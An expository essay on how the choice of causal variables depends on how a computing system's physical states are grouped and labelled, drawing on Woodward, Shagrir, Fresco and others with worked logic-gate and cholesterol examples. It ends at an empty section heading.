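# How the choice of causal variables depends on what counts as a state of a computing system

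## What is chosen when the variables of a causal explanation are chosen?

A causal explanation picks out features of a system that can change and describes how changing one would change another. For a computer or a brain, those features are usually states: a wire is high or low, a memory cell holds a 1, a nerve cell fires. Philosophers and computer scientists write such explanations as causal models, which are built from variables. Someone has to decide which voltages count as one state and which as another, because the physical system does not come with its variables marked. The philosopher James Woodward begins *The Problem of Variable Choice* (2015) by observing that many methods of causal inference, and many philosophical treatments of causation, reach different conclusions about the same system depending on which variables a researcher uses.

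### Models and interventions

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, define a causal model as a pair M = (V, F), where V is a set of variables, each with its own set of possible values, and F is a set of functions, one for each variable. The function for a variable X takes the values of certain other variables, called the "parents" of X, and returns a value for X. A variable without parents gets a constant. If no variable depends on itself through a loop, the model has exactly one solution, which can be found by starting with the parentless variables and working forward.

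A simple causal model can describe a switch that controls a lamp through a relay. In a relay, current through a coil pulls a metal contact shut, which closes a second circuit. The variable S is 1 when the switch is closed, R is 1 when the relay's contact is closed, and L is 1 when the lamp is lit. Otherwise, each is 0. The functions are S = 1, R = S and L = R, and the solution is that all three variables equal 1. The model has no variables for the battery or the filament, and assumes that the battery is charged and the filament is unbroken. Every causal model has background assumptions like these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the example of a gas grill whose equations cover the knob, the igniter and the flame, but assume that oxygen is present.

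An intervention sets one variable to a value while leaving the mechanisms of the others unchanged. For example, a piece of card between the relay's contacts makes R = 0 whether the switch is open or closed. In the model, R = 0 replaces R = S, and the other two equations stay the same. The new solution is S = 1, R = 0, L = 0, so the lamp goes out and the switch stays closed. If the switch is then opened, the card removed and the lamp lit from a separate battery, L becomes 1 but S and R remain at 0, because changing a variable affects only the variables that depend on it. Setting a variable therefore differs from observing it. A person who sees the lamp lit can infer that the switch is closed, unless they lit the lamp with the separate battery.

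Interventions can also distinguish causal structures that observation alone cannot. Suppose an electrician has wired the lamp directly to the switch, so that the relay still responds to the switch but powers nothing. The functions become R = S and L = S.

| Action | Lamp when L = R | Lamp when L = S |
|---|---|---|
| Close the switch | lit | lit |
| Open the switch | dark | dark |
| Close the switch, hold the relay open | dark | lit |
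| Open the switch, hold the relay shut | lit | dark |

Someone who only worked the switch could watch for years without telling the two circuits apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* makes the same point with linear equations. Two systems of equations can fit the same correlations but predict different results under an intervention, and on the interventionist view the right system is the one that predicts those results correctly.

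### Two accounts and their starting points

Some philosophers take causes and effects to be events, and others take them to be facts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation*, those who work with causal models often assume that causes and effects are values of variables. On this view, the cause of the lamp being lit would be R having the value 1.

On a difference-making account, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. Woodward's interventionism, the main version, sets conditions on which changes to X count as interventions. The intervention alone must set X. It must not affect Y by a route that bypasses X, as happens when an experimenter hands out an inert pill and the patients recover because somebody is treating them. It must not result from something that affects Y by another route, and it must leave Y's other causes as they were.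 These conditions use causal terms, so the account can't reduce causation to something non-causal. Its defenders accept this, but reply that the conditions never require one to know already whether X causes Y, and that experiments would be hard to make sense of otherwise. The account therefore takes as given the variables themselves and some causal knowledge about neighbouring matters. *Variable relativity of causation is good* (2022) recounts that Woodward's original 2003 definition explicitly made X a cause relative to a particular set of variables. In 2008 Woodward removed this relativity from the broadest notion of cause. But even on the later definition, X and Y must be variables with values before anyone can ask whether setting one changes the other.

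A mechanistic account explains a phenomenon by showing the organised parts and activities that produce it. *Computing Mechanisms* (Piccinini 2007) applies this to computers by describing a system's components, their functions and their organisation, and showing how these together give the system its capacities. A computer is made up of processors and memory, which are made up of registers and circuits, which are in turn made up of logic gates. Each gate takes one or two digits and returns a digit by a fixed rule. Because the parts have functions, a relay whose contacts have welded together counts as broken, whereas a bare causal model of it just has a different mathematical function for R. The account therefore starts from a list of parts and functions. To identify a system's components, functions and organisation, Piccinini writes, "I defer to the relevant community of scientists."

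### Sorting the voltages on a wire

The switch was easy to describe with the values 0 and 1 because it snaps from one position to the other. But the voltage of a wire in a digital circuit can take any value between, say, 0 and 5 volts, so an engineer who calls the wire "low" or "high" is applying a rule. Suppose the rule counts anything up to 0.8 volts as low and anything from 2 volts upwards as high. Then 0.3 and 0.6 volts are the same state, and 2.4 volts is a different one. Individuating states means specifying when two physical conditions of a system count as the same state.

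Under this rule, 1.4 volts is neither low nor high. Piccinini notes that voltages far enough from both chosen values do not count as digits, and that timing matters, because a memory cell changing state passes through voltages that must be disregarded. A workable rule therefore specifies when to read the voltage as well as which voltages count. The gap between low and high also creates a problem for the causal model. A variable's values should be mutually exclusive and cover every case, so a modeller must either add a third value for "neither" or restrict the model to times when the circuit is working normally and has settled.

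Grouping is this sorting of physical conditions into states. Labelling is the later step of assigning symbols such as 0 and 1 to those states. *Individuation Without Representation* (Dewhurst 2016) discusses a device, due to the philosopher Mark Sprevak, that is an AND gate under one labelling and an OR gate under another. The device has two inputs, and it puts out 5 volts if both inputs are at 5 volts and 0 volts otherwise. If 1 stands for 5 volts, the device is an AND gate, whose output is 1 only if both inputs are 1. If 1 stands for 0 volts instead, it is an OR gate, whose output is 1 if at least one input is 1. Swapping the labels changes neither the device's physical makeup nor its causal structure, since the swap only exchanges the names of values one for one, and any intervention that altered the output before the swap still alters it.

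Regrouping the lamp's states can also change whether an intervention makes a difference to them. Suppose the lamp is dark at 0 volts, glows dimly at 3 and shines at 5, and someone raises the voltage on the wire from 0 to 3. This changes the lamp's state if its two states are "dark" and "giving some light", but not if they are "too weak to read by" and "bright enough to read by". The wire, the intervention and the light are the same in both descriptions.

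In *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir argue that philosophers have treated these two matters as one. Computational indeterminacy is the fact that one physical system can satisfy the descriptions of several computations at once. They call it functional indeterminacy when it comes from how physical states are grouped. For example, a gate that responds to three ranges of voltage becomes one two-state device or another depending on which ranges one merges. They call it interpretative indeterminacy when it comes from the meaning that someone attaches to the groups.

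A modeller of a single lamp may do well to record every voltage and every level of brightness, since coarser descriptions discard information. As a general policy, however, distinguishing states this finely could mean that no two devices ever perform the same computation. Dewhurst, who wants to individuate computing devices by their physical structure alone, admits that his view might imply this when taken to its logical extreme, since no two devices are physically alike in every detail. He suggests either accepting this conclusion or letting the relevant experts say which physical differences matter, but says he is unsure how a mechanist ought to respond.

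### Four decisions

"Choosing the variables" is thus a loose phrase, and merging values is only one of the decisions it covers.

Choosing variables first requires choosing which parts of the system they will describe. The model of the lamp circuit has a variable for the relay and none for the casing. Piccinini likewise sets aside a computer's battery, fan and case because they do not handle digits. The choice is harder in a nervous system. Papayannopoulos and colleagues point out that a scientist can group the local changes in a large neuron's dendrites, cell body and the zone where spikes begin in different ways, and arrive at different but equally legitimate structures.

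Choosing a variable also means choosing which quantity it represents. A wire has both a voltage and a temperature, which vary continuously in the same place and at the same time. Voltage is the natural choice for a digital circuit, but an engineer who wants to know why the circuit fails on hot afternoons would choose temperature.

The easiest decision to overlook is which variables to put together in one model. In the lamp circuit, R is a direct cause of L until someone adds a variable for the wire between them. *Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* accordingly asks when a variable is fit to serve as a cause relative to a set of variables. But the other variables in a model can also determine whether a variable is a cause at all, as an example from Geiger and colleagues shows. They study causal abstraction, the relation between a detailed causal model and a simpler one where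 matching interventions on the two models have matching effects.

In this example, a circuit has four inputs, A1 to A4, all at 0. B1 is 1 if A1 and A2 are equal, B2 is 1 if A3 and A4 are equal, and the output C is 1 if B1 and B2 are equal. So B1, B2 and C all start at 1. Setting B1 to 0 makes it differ from B2, which changes C to 0, so B1 is a cause of C.

The same circuit can be described with different intermediate variables. D1 always has the same value as B1, and D2 is 1 if B1 and B2 are equal. No information is lost, because B2 can be worked out from D1 and D2. In the new model, D1 depends on A1 and A2, D2 depends directly on all four inputs, and C copies D2. If D1 is set to 0, D2 stays at 1 because it depends on the inputs and not on D1, so C stays at 1 too. D1 is therefore not a cause of C in this model, although D1 and B1 represent the same condition of the circuit.

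Both results are correct. An intervention on one variable leaves the mechanisms of the other variables unchanged, and the two models differ in what those other variables are. Changing D1 while D2 stays at 1 means, in the first model, changing B1 and B2 together, so they remain equal and the output does not change. If B1 and B2 correspond to separate gates on the board, that is a good reason to prefer the first model, but it is a fact about the system's parts that the equations do not contain.

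### Whether the sorting can come from the account

Causal claims are about variables, and variables presuppose a way of sorting physical conditions into states. Can we derive that sorting from an account of causation, or must we choose it before we can apply one?

Voltages can be grouped into states by their effects, but only if the effects are grouped too. On this approach, two voltages are the same state if the next gate responds to both in the same way. Piccinini similarly requires that a mechanism normally process digits of one type alike and digits of different types differently. But a gate fed 0.3 volts and then 0.6 volts will probably produce slightly different output voltages, and these count as the same response only if both fall within one output state. The outputs could be grouped by their effects on the next gate, and so on along the chain until it reaches something whose states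 people already agree on, such as a lit lamp or a printed character. The chain as a whole may determine how the voltages are grouped, or it may only carry back a grouping that somebody applied to the final output.

Others expect the sorting to come from outside the causal facts. *Computation in Context* (2024) holds that a system implements a computation only relative to a "labelling scheme", a specific way of regarding the system computationally, but that the grounds for adopting a scheme need not be arbitrary. Shagrir (2022), in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, appeals to content, or what the states represent, and argues that a difference in content can lead to a different grouping of the same physical states. Woodward stays closer to causation and defends criteria by which some variables serve causal analysis better than others.

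The question also arises for researchers who study the inside of an artificial neural network, a program made of many simple connected units, because its internal state is a long list of numbers, none of which is labeled as a variable. Researchers can read and reset every number, so two researchers could agree on every measurement and still disagree about what causes what inside the network if they had sorted its states differently.

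## Can one device have several sets of computational states?

Sprevak's gate, which is an AND or an OR gate depending on the labels, works with two exact voltages. *The indeterminacy of computation* (Fresco, Copeland and Wolf, 2021) describes a more realistic version called gate G. Its low voltages lie between 0.2 and 0.7 volts and its high voltages between 1.0 and 1.5 volts. Its output is high only if both inputs are high.

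| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If high is 1 | If low is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low | high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| high | low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| high | high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

The fourth column is the table for AND, and the fifth is the table for OR with its rows in a different order. Fresco and colleagues call the list of physical inputs and outputs the device's "grounding function". A device is "multiply specifiable" if the same symbols can be assigned to its voltages in two ways that give functions with different outputs for at least one input. Gate G is multiply specifiable because the input 0, 1 gives 0 under one assignment and 1 under the other. The grounding function isn't open to choice in the same way, because a proposed grounding function is a scientific hypothesis about how the device behaves, and measurements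 can refute it.

Two functions are duals if exchanging every 0 and 1 turns one into the other, as it does with AND and OR. Doherty, in *Computational Individuation*, points out that every gate with a dual has the same ambiguity. A NAND gate, which reverses the output of AND, is also a NOR gate, which reverses the output of OR. An XOR gate, whose output is 1 if exactly one input is 1, is also an XNOR gate, whose output is 1 if the inputs are equal. A NOT gate doesn't have this ambiguity, because it turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so the exchange leaves its table unchanged. Such functions are called self-dual.

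### A device with three voltage levels

With gate G, everyone can agree that there are two states and which voltages belong to each. *Content, Computation and Externalism* (Shagrir 2001) describes a device for which the number of states and their voltage ranges are also open. Its two gates, a and b, receive the same pair of inputs, and their outputs depend on whether each input is low (0 to 2.5 volts), middle (2.5 to 5) or high (5 to 10). Both gates put out a low voltage if both inputs are low. Gate a puts out a high voltage if both inputs are high, and gate b does so if exactly one input is high. In all other cases the output is in the middle range. *The Role of the Environment in Computational Explanations* (Harbecke and Shagrir 2019) lists the nine combinations.

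| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output of gate a | Output of gate b |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | low |
| low | middle | middle | middle |
| low | high | middle | high |
| middle | low | middle | middle |
| middle | middle | middle | middle |
| middle | high | middle | high |
| high | low | middle | high |
| high | middle | middle | high |
| high | high | high | middle |

Suppose an engineer groups the middle range with the high range, so that anything above 2.5 volts is a 1. Then only the top row has two 0s as inputs, and both gates output a 0 for it. In every other row, at least one input is a 1 and both outputs are middle or high, which count as 1s, so both gates are OR gates under this grouping.

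If the engineer instead groups the middle range with the low range, only voltages above 5 are 1s. Gate a then outputs 1 only in the bottom row, where both inputs are 1, so it is an AND gate. Gate b outputs 1 in the four rows where exactly one input is 1. Its output in the bottom row is in the middle range, which now counts as 0, so gate b is an XOR gate.

| Inputs | a, middle with high | b, middle with high | a, middle with low | b, middle with low |
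|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Gate | OR | OR | AND | XOR |

Nine rows shrink to four only because the rows that merge have the same output, which is not true of every grouping. The remaining way to make two states out of three groups low with high and leaves the middle on its own. Gate a gives a low output for two low inputs, but a middle output for one low and one high input. Under this grouping the two input pairs are the same but the outputs differ, so gate a's output is no longer a function of its inputs. Gate b fails in a similar way. The device's behaviour therefore rules out some groupings, but more than one remains possible.

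The choice between them matters for saying what the device is for. Shagrir notes that with the line at 5 volts, the two gates add. Gate a gives the left digit of the sum and gate b gives the right digit, so 1 and 1 give 10, which is two in binary. With the line at 2.5 volts, the same device returns 00 for two 0s and 11 for any other inputs, which is not addition.

One objection is that the device really has three states, and the two-state descriptions only summarize the nine rows. Shagrir answers that the classification of computing systems doesn't depend on which structure is deeper. He also offers a variant in which the gates have only two voltage states, but their temperatures form a second structure. If the currents are positive or negative and the temperature depends only on their size, there may be no single table from which both structures follow. However, the variant avoids the objection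 by adding another physical quantity, so it doesn't answer the objection for the original device. That device's nine-row table does contain everything in the two smaller ones, and it is the right table for predicting the output voltage. But its three ranges already group continuous voltages, and the table doesn't show whether the gates respond differently to 6 volts and 9.

A person can also regroup only the outputs. Harbecke and Shagrir imagine a marshaller guiding aircraft on the ground, who hears beeps in his earphones. He raises both arms if he hears a beep on both sides, and one arm if he hears a beep on only one side. If a beep counts as 1 and silence as 0, he works as an AND gate when only two raised arms count as 1, and as an OR gate when one raised arm is enough.

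### Labels and groups

Papayannopoulos and colleagues distinguish interpretative indeterminacy, which concerns labels, from functional indeterminacy, which concerns groups. Gate G illustrates the first and the three-level device illustrates the second. A quick test is to exchange 0 and 1 in one description and see whether this produces the other. For gate b, the exchange turns XOR into XNOR and OR into AND, but never XOR into OR, so more than the labels must have changed. Gate a is easier to misread because its two groupings give OR and AND, which the exchange does turn into each other. But 1 stands for the higher voltages in both descriptions, and the difference is in how they group a voltage such as 4.

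A device can be open to regrouping, relabelling or both. Gate b is open to both, so it is an OR, AND, XOR or XNOR gate depending on the grouping and labelling chosen. An ordinary gate with two clearly separated voltages may be open only to relabelling, while a three-level device whose groupings all gave self-dual functions would be open only to regrouping. Fresco and colleagues fit regrouping and relabelling into one framework by letting two voltage ranges receive the same symbol, and they leave open whether the two are really distinct.

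In 2020 Piccinini called relabelling "a purely observer-dependent maneuver" which changes neither how a system works nor what it can do. He thinks the real difficulty is finding the right grouping. Fresco and colleagues argue that relabelling matters, because a neuroscientist who explains an animal's behaviour by saying that some neurons compute AND needs a reason to prefer this to OR. The neuroscientist could claim only that the neurons compute one or the other, which would still predict what they do. Fresco and colleagues object that this claim is less informative than either alternative and would end the investigation too soon.

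Doherty thinks that relabelling threatens even the difference between 0 and 1. In gate G the two voltages have different roles, because the output is low whenever the inputs differ. But in a system that has AND, OR and NOT gates, swapping the digits throughout turns the AND gates into OR gates and vice versa, and the overall pattern stays the same. Doherty concludes that anyone who identifies digits purely by their place in the pattern must say that there is only one digit, which is absurd. This seems too quick, because a NOT gate never returns the digit it receives, so the pattern needs two digits even if it doesn't determine which is which. The argument does show that the names "0" and "1" can't come from the pattern alone. Piccinini's point about the causal structure of the device still holds.

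### How far the phenomenon extends

Fresco and colleagues show that Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1, are more often ambiguous when they have more inputs. A function of n inputs has a table with 2^n rows and two possible outputs for each row, so there are 2^(2^n) such functions. The unambiguous ones are self-dual, meaning that flipping every input also flips the output. If a self-dual function gives 1 for the inputs 0, 1, 1, for instance, it must give 0 for 1, 0, 0. Only half of its rows can be chosen freely, so there are 2^(2^(n−1)) self-dual functions. They make up a quarter of all functions with two inputs and only one in 65,536 with five. This count treats every function as equally likely, but engineered circuits and nervous systems are not random samples of these functions. Fresco and colleagues claim only that the count shifts the burden of proof to those who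 think the ambiguity disappears in larger systems.

The same is possible with continuous quantities. Suppose a box outputs the sum of two input voltages, so that 2 volts and 3 volts give 5 volts. If n volts stands for 2ⁿ, the inputs are 4 and 8 and the output is 32, so the box multiplies. A slide rule works this way. Its user adds two lengths, and the scales are marked so that the result reads as a product. Fresco and colleagues argue that saying the box just adds, because 2 volts and 3 volts make 5 volts, confuses the accumulation of voltages with the addition of numbers.

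Regrouping a device's physical states can also change whether it counts as doing continuous arithmetic or logic. Papayannopoulos and colleagues describe a gate whose output voltage is the product of its input voltages, each of which lies near 0, between 0.4 and 0.5, or between 0.8 and 0.9. The gate multiplies if each exact voltage counts as a separate state. If we only distinguish high voltages (above 0.5) from low ones, the output is high only when both inputs are high, so the gate computes AND if high means 1 and OR if high means 0.

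The neural examples differ in how much evidence supports them. Shagrir imagines a neuron whose signals range from 0 to 10 millivolts and could be divided at either 5 or 2.5, but he concedes that firing rates would be more realistic. Fresco and colleagues discuss a real neuron, the locust's lobula giant movement detector, which responds to objects on a collision course. Its firing peaks when the object reaches a certain angular size on the retina, and this usually triggers an escape. The neuroscientist Fabrizio Gabbiani and colleagues asked whether the neuron adds or multiplies two signals, one related to the object's angular size and the other to its angular velocity. Sums could not fit the firing rates they had recorded. Their evidence favours a process in which the neuron's branches compress the velocity signal logarithmically, the two signals are added, and the zone where spikes begin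 exponentiates the sum. Adding logarithms and then exponentiating is equivalent to multiplying.

This settles what the whole neuron does, but according to Fresco and colleagues, it does not settle what the part where the signals meet does. Considered alone, that part can be adding or multiplying, just like the box. The match with the box is only approximate, since the size signal follows an S-shaped curve and not a logarithmic one. Still, the case shows that the choice of labels can rest on a fact that an experimenter can discover. Whether the earlier stages deliver logarithms does not depend on anyone's choice of symbols. Fresco and colleagues also suggest that brains might reuse one structure for several tasks by drawing different computations from it, but they present this as speculation and offer no evidence.

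A whole machine may also have several sets of computational states. In *Computation, implementation, cognition*, Shagrir argues that the laws of nature allow one system to implement several complex automata at once. An automaton is a set of states with rules for moving between them. Hilary Putnam and John Searle make the much stronger claim that almost every physical system implements every computation.

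### Does the device perform all of these computations?

One reply is to accept that the device performs every computation it implements. The philosopher David Chalmers takes this view, according to Papayannopoulos and colleagues. He requires a system's states to have the right causal connections, and where several sets of states meet this requirement, he is content to say that the system performs several computations. Harbecke and Shagrir make three objections.

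They first object that neither scientists nor other people talk this way. We say that a cashier is adding, not that she is also subtracting. David Marr, in his theory of vision, considered several mathematical operations that could find the edges in an image and concluded that the visual system computes the most economical one. Marr's example supports the objection less than it seems to, because the operations he compared give different results for the same image. He was therefore mostly choosing between rival hypotheses about what the neurons do, not between two descriptions of one process. The cashier example shows that people mention one computation at a time, which Chalmers could accept.

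The objection about equivalence is more fundamental. Harbecke and Shagrir imagine an exact copy of a person's brain, except that one neuron has three stable states where the original has two. If a system's computational identity consists of everything it implements, the copy differs computationally from the original, and almost any two physical systems will differ too. Shagrir had earlier argued that, on this view, a cognitive theory of how people see depth could not cover two people whose neurons differed slightly. A defender of the reply can say that two systems are equivalent with respect to a particular computation if both perform it, whatever else they do. Shagrir himself compares this to a physicist treating a piece of wood and a piece of metal as equivalent because they have the same temperature. He insists that the observer does not choose the task that picks out the computation,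 since a visual system extracts depth whether or not anyone wants to explain how. That may be so, but he also grants that the other structures are really there. The remaining dispute is over whether the word "computation" should cover all of them or only the one that serves the task.

Finally, Harbecke and Shagrir object that far too many things would be computers. A water tap with two inlets lets water out if water enters through either, so it would be an OR gate, and people could find computations in hurricanes and seasons too. Dewhurst accepts that extremely many systems compute. Shagrir also says in his 2022 book that we can live with modest forms of this conclusion, so it is hard to treat the tap as a refutation.

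Even someone who accepts that the device performs all the computations must choose how to group the voltage ranges when explaining one of its outputs by its inputs. Raising an input from 2 volts to 4 changes it from 0 to 1 if the middle range is grouped with the high range, but leaves it at 0 if the middle range is grouped with the low range.

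## Can difference-making decide which states are causes?

An engineer has to decide which voltages count as the same state before asking whether an intervention on an input of gate a in the three-level device would change its output. Still, this difference-making test may work badly under some groupings of voltages, and that would be a reason to reject those groupings regardless of what the device is for. Woodward's criteria for choosing variables offer reasons of this kind.

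### Woodward's criteria

Most of the criteria concern how variables behave together under interventions. Philosophers such as David Lewis asked instead whether each property, on its own, is "natural". Roughly, a property is natural if the things that have it really resemble one another.

A variable should be a clear target for an intervention, so that a researcher knows what setting it to a value would involve. The voltage on a wire is a clear target, but *Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* points out that race often isn't, because researchers disagree about whether race is biological, social or a bit of both. They would therefore also disagree about whether a particular intervention changes race or something else.

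A variable should also have unambiguous effects. Setting it to a given value should have the same result however one goes about it.

Woodward also asks that the variables in a model be independently fixable, meaning that an intervention could set each variable to any of its values, whatever values the others have. Suppose a train can reach a station by the left or the right track, and a lever decides which. If one variable records which track the train takes, the lever makes no difference to whether the train arrives. But a modeller might use two variables, one for whether the train is on the left track and one for whether it is on the right. If the "left" variable is held at "no" and the "right" variable is changed from "yes" to "no", the train doesn't arrive, so the lever looks like a cause of the arrival. These two variables aren't independently fixable, because one train can't be on both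 tracks.

Under this criterion, an engineer also can't put both groupings into one model to avoid choosing between them. Suppose one variable records whether an input is above 2.5 volts and another records whether it is above 5. Nobody can set them independently, because any voltage above 5 is also above 2.5. The engineer has to pick one of the two variables or replace both with one three-valued variable.

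Other considerations are matters of degree. A choice of variables is better if people can measure and manipulate them in practice, if the causal relationships between them are stable (they continue to hold when background conditions change), and if the model is sparse, with few causal connections. These considerations can conflict. In *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011), the computer scientist Joseph Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock accept that such considerations will not usually single out one choice. They suggest criticising a bad choice by showing that its equations make inaccurate, misleading or incomplete predictions about what people would observe or what interventions would do.

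### Raising total cholesterol

The standard example of a variable with ambiguous effects comes from Spirtes and Scheines's *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*. Using invented numbers, they imagine researchers who find that high total cholesterol is associated with heart disease and recommend lowering it. The researchers don't know that total cholesterol includes both LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it.

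| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Probability of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0.4 |
| high | low | medium | 0.1 |
| low | high | medium | 0.8 |
| high | high | high | 0.3 |

For someone with low levels of both HDL and LDL, raising total cholesterol to medium cuts their risk from 0.4 to 0.1 if the HDL rises, but doubles it to 0.8 if the LDL rises. Setting total cholesterol to medium therefore has no single effect on risk. Spirtes and Scheines call such a manipulation ambiguous, because the value of the manipulated variable does not determine the values of the underlying variables.

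Statistics don't remove the ambiguity. In the imagined population, a fifth of people have high HDL and two fifths have high LDL, independently of each other. About 61% of those with medium total cholesterol therefore have heart disease, which doesn't match the risk from either way of producing a medium level. A randomised trial could mislead too. It would give the risk for the particular diet or drug tested, and Spirtes and Scheines note that nothing in the results would show that another diet might have the opposite effect. The most informative accurate answer is that the risk is either 10% or 80%.

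*Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* then changes the numbers so that the risk of heart disease is 0.1 at low total cholesterol, 0.3 at medium and 0.8 at high, whichever component is responsible. Setting the total to medium now has a determinate effect on heart disease. But HDL also causes a second disease, with a probability of 0.9 when HDL is high and 0.2 when it is low, so the effect on that disease still depends on which component rises. Total cholesterol is therefore a good variable for explaining heart disease but a bad one for explaining the second disease. The paper concludes that an intervention is well defined only relative to an effect of interest.

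In medicine, it would be a coincidence if the two routes to a medium level of total cholesterol carried exactly the same risk. Many methods for inferring causes from data assume that such coincidences don't happen, and Spirtes and Scheines have to relax this assumption to allow for such a variable in the second version of their example. Engineers, however, build this kind of equality into digital circuits so that the next stage responds in the same way to every voltage that counts as high.

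If a variable is too ambiguous, the remedy is to replace it with its components, here HDL and LDL. But *Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* points out that coarse variables are easier to measure and cover more cases, so researchers may reasonably accept some ambiguity instead of always choosing the finest variables available.

### Interventions on gate a

Splitting gate a's voltages into two states at 2.5 volts makes it an OR gate, and splitting them at 5 volts makes it an AND gate.

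Suppose an engineer holds input 2 high and raises input 1 from low to high, which raises the output from middle to high. With the split at 2.5 volts, input 1 changes from 0 to 1 but the output stays at 1, so the intervention makes no difference. With the split at 5 volts, both input 1 and the output change from 0 to 1.

Whether a particular input counts as a cause therefore also depends on where the split between 0 and 1 is placed. A but-for cause is one without which the effect would not have occurred. When both inputs are high, changing either one to low changes the output to middle. With the split at 2.5 volts, middle still counts as 1, so neither input is a but-for cause of the output being 1. With the split at 5 volts, middle counts as 0, so each input is a but-for cause.

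Under both groupings, the inputs can affect the output. Woodward's basic notion of a cause requires only that some intervention would make a difference in some circumstances. Raising input 1 from low to high changes the OR gate's output when input 2 is low, and the AND gate's output when input 2 is high.

One could also blame the but-for test, which is known to give odd results when either of two causes would be enough to produce the effect. If two people throw rocks at a bottle and either rock would have broken it, neither throw is a but-for cause of the bottle's breaking. Under some definitions designed for such cases, input 1 can count as a cause if the output would depend on it when input 2 is set to 0. Under such a definition, each high input is a cause of the OR gate's output, and the groupings no longer give conflicting results in this case.

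They still disagree when input 1 is low and input 2 is high. The output is then in the middle range.

| | Split at 2.5 volts | Split at 5 volts |
|---|---|---|
| Actual inputs and output | 0, 1 → 1 | 0, 1 → 0 |
| After changing input 1 | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| After changing input 2 | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| Input that makes a difference | input 2 | input 1 |

A more refined definition doesn't help. Changing an input of an OR gate from 0 to 1 never turns the output from 1 to 0, whatever the other input is, so input 1 can't be a cause with the split at 2.5 volts. The same reasoning excludes input 2 with the split at 5 volts. But the two causal claims are compatible. In volts, the output is above 2.5 because input 2 is, and it is not above 5 because input 1 is not. Both claims are true of the gate at the same moment, and they explain different facts about its output.

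Relabelling changes none of these results. If the split stays at 2.5 volts but 0 stands for the higher voltages and 1 for the lower ones, the OR gate becomes an AND gate, and the case where both inputs are high becomes 0, 0 → 0. Changing either input alone to 1 leaves the output at 0, so neither input is a but-for cause, just as before. This holds for any device, because swapping the labels only renames the values one for one.

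The argument covers relabelling each variable separately, but a redescription that mixes variables can change causal verdicts without losing information, as in the circuit with B1 and D1. In *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, Spirtes uses pairs of particles on a line to make the related point that whether an action manipulates a given variable depends on which other variables are in the set. Pushing one particle and leaving the other alone changes one variable if the variables are the two positions, but changes both if they are the midpoint and the distance between the particles.

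### Testing the groupings for ambiguity

The requirement of unambiguous effects excludes some groupings of the voltages. When the low and high ranges are merged into one state, "outer", the gate's output is no longer a function of its inputs, so setting an input to "outer" can be an ambiguous intervention. Suppose input 2 is high and an engineer sets input 1 to "outer". Gate a's output is then "middle" or "outer" depending on whether the engineer used a low or a high voltage, just as the effect of a medium cholesterol level depends on which component rose. If input 2 is in the middle range, gate a's output is also in the middle range whatever input 1 is, but one ambiguous case is enough to rule out the grouping.

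The other two groupings pass because they merge only rows of the gate's table whose outputs also count as the same. With the split at 2.5 volts, for example, changing an input from middle to high either leaves the output unchanged or moves it between middle and high, which both count as 1.

An engineer could also group the inputs one way and the output another. There are three ways to group the voltages into two states on each side, which makes nine pairings. For both gates, only the two pairings that split the inputs and output at the same voltage pass the test. For example, if the inputs of gate a are split at 2.5 volts and its output at 5, two inputs of 1 could be two middle voltages, which give 0, or two high voltages, which give 1. The grouping of the output therefore constrains the grouping of the inputs.

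But even the two successful groupings pass the test only because the output is grouped too. Suppose the effect to be explained is which of the three ranges the output is in. The split at 2.5 volts is then ambiguous, because with input 2 high, setting input 1 somewhere above 2.5 volts can produce a middle or a high output. The split at 5 volts also fails, because with input 2 low, an input 1 of up to 5 volts can produce a low or a middle output. The engineer then needs a variable with all three ranges as values. So the test rules out one of the three ways of making two states, but it gives no reason to prefer either of the other two for explaining the gate's full behaviour.

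### Proportionality

Proportionality requires that a cause be described in as much detail as the effect depends on, and no more. The philosopher Stephen Yablo proposed it in 1992 with the example of a pigeon trained to peck only at red things. When shown a scarlet target, the pigeon pecks. It seems better to say that it pecked because the target was red than because the target was scarlet, since it would have pecked at any other shade of red too.

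Woodward turned this into a two-part condition on variables. The causal claim should accurately describe the conditions under which the effect would take its alternative states, and it should not distinguish between states of the cause that make no difference to the effect. The variable "red or not red" meets both parts. "Scarlet or not scarlet" fails the first, because it wrongly implies that a crimson target would have left the pigeon idle. A variable with a separate value for every shade meets the first but fails the second, because it distinguishes between shades that make no difference to pecking.

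Suppose a relay is connected to the output of gate a, and its contact is closed whenever the voltage is above 2.5 volts and open otherwise. (A real relay usually releases at a lower voltage than it closes at, but that makes no difference here.) The effect is whether the contact is open or closed. Splitting the output at 2.5 volts gives a proportional variable, because every change in its value opens or closes the contact. A split at 5 volts is inaccurate, because "not above 5" covers both 1 volt, which leaves the contact open, and 4 volts, which closes it. Keeping all three ranges is accurate but too detailed, because middle and high voltages both close the contact.

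If a relay closes only above 5 volts, the split at 5 is proportional. The split at 2.5 is inaccurate, because "above 2.5" covers both 4 volts, which leaves the contact open, and 7 volts, which closes it. The choice of relay also determines where to split the inputs, since only matching splits are unambiguous. If the effect is the state of the 2.5-volt relay, the inputs should be split at 2.5 volts, and the gate works as an OR gate. If the effect is the state of the 5-volt relay, they should be split at 5 volts, and the gate works as an AND gate.

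An engineer can connect both relays at once. Each split is then proportional to one relay, and the variable with three values is proportional to the two relays together, since they have three possible joint states (both open, only the 2.5-volt relay closed, both closed). Proportionality determines a grouping only once someone has chosen an effect to explain. The choice of effect may have to depend on the device's function or on what its states represent.

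### Franklin-Hall's objection

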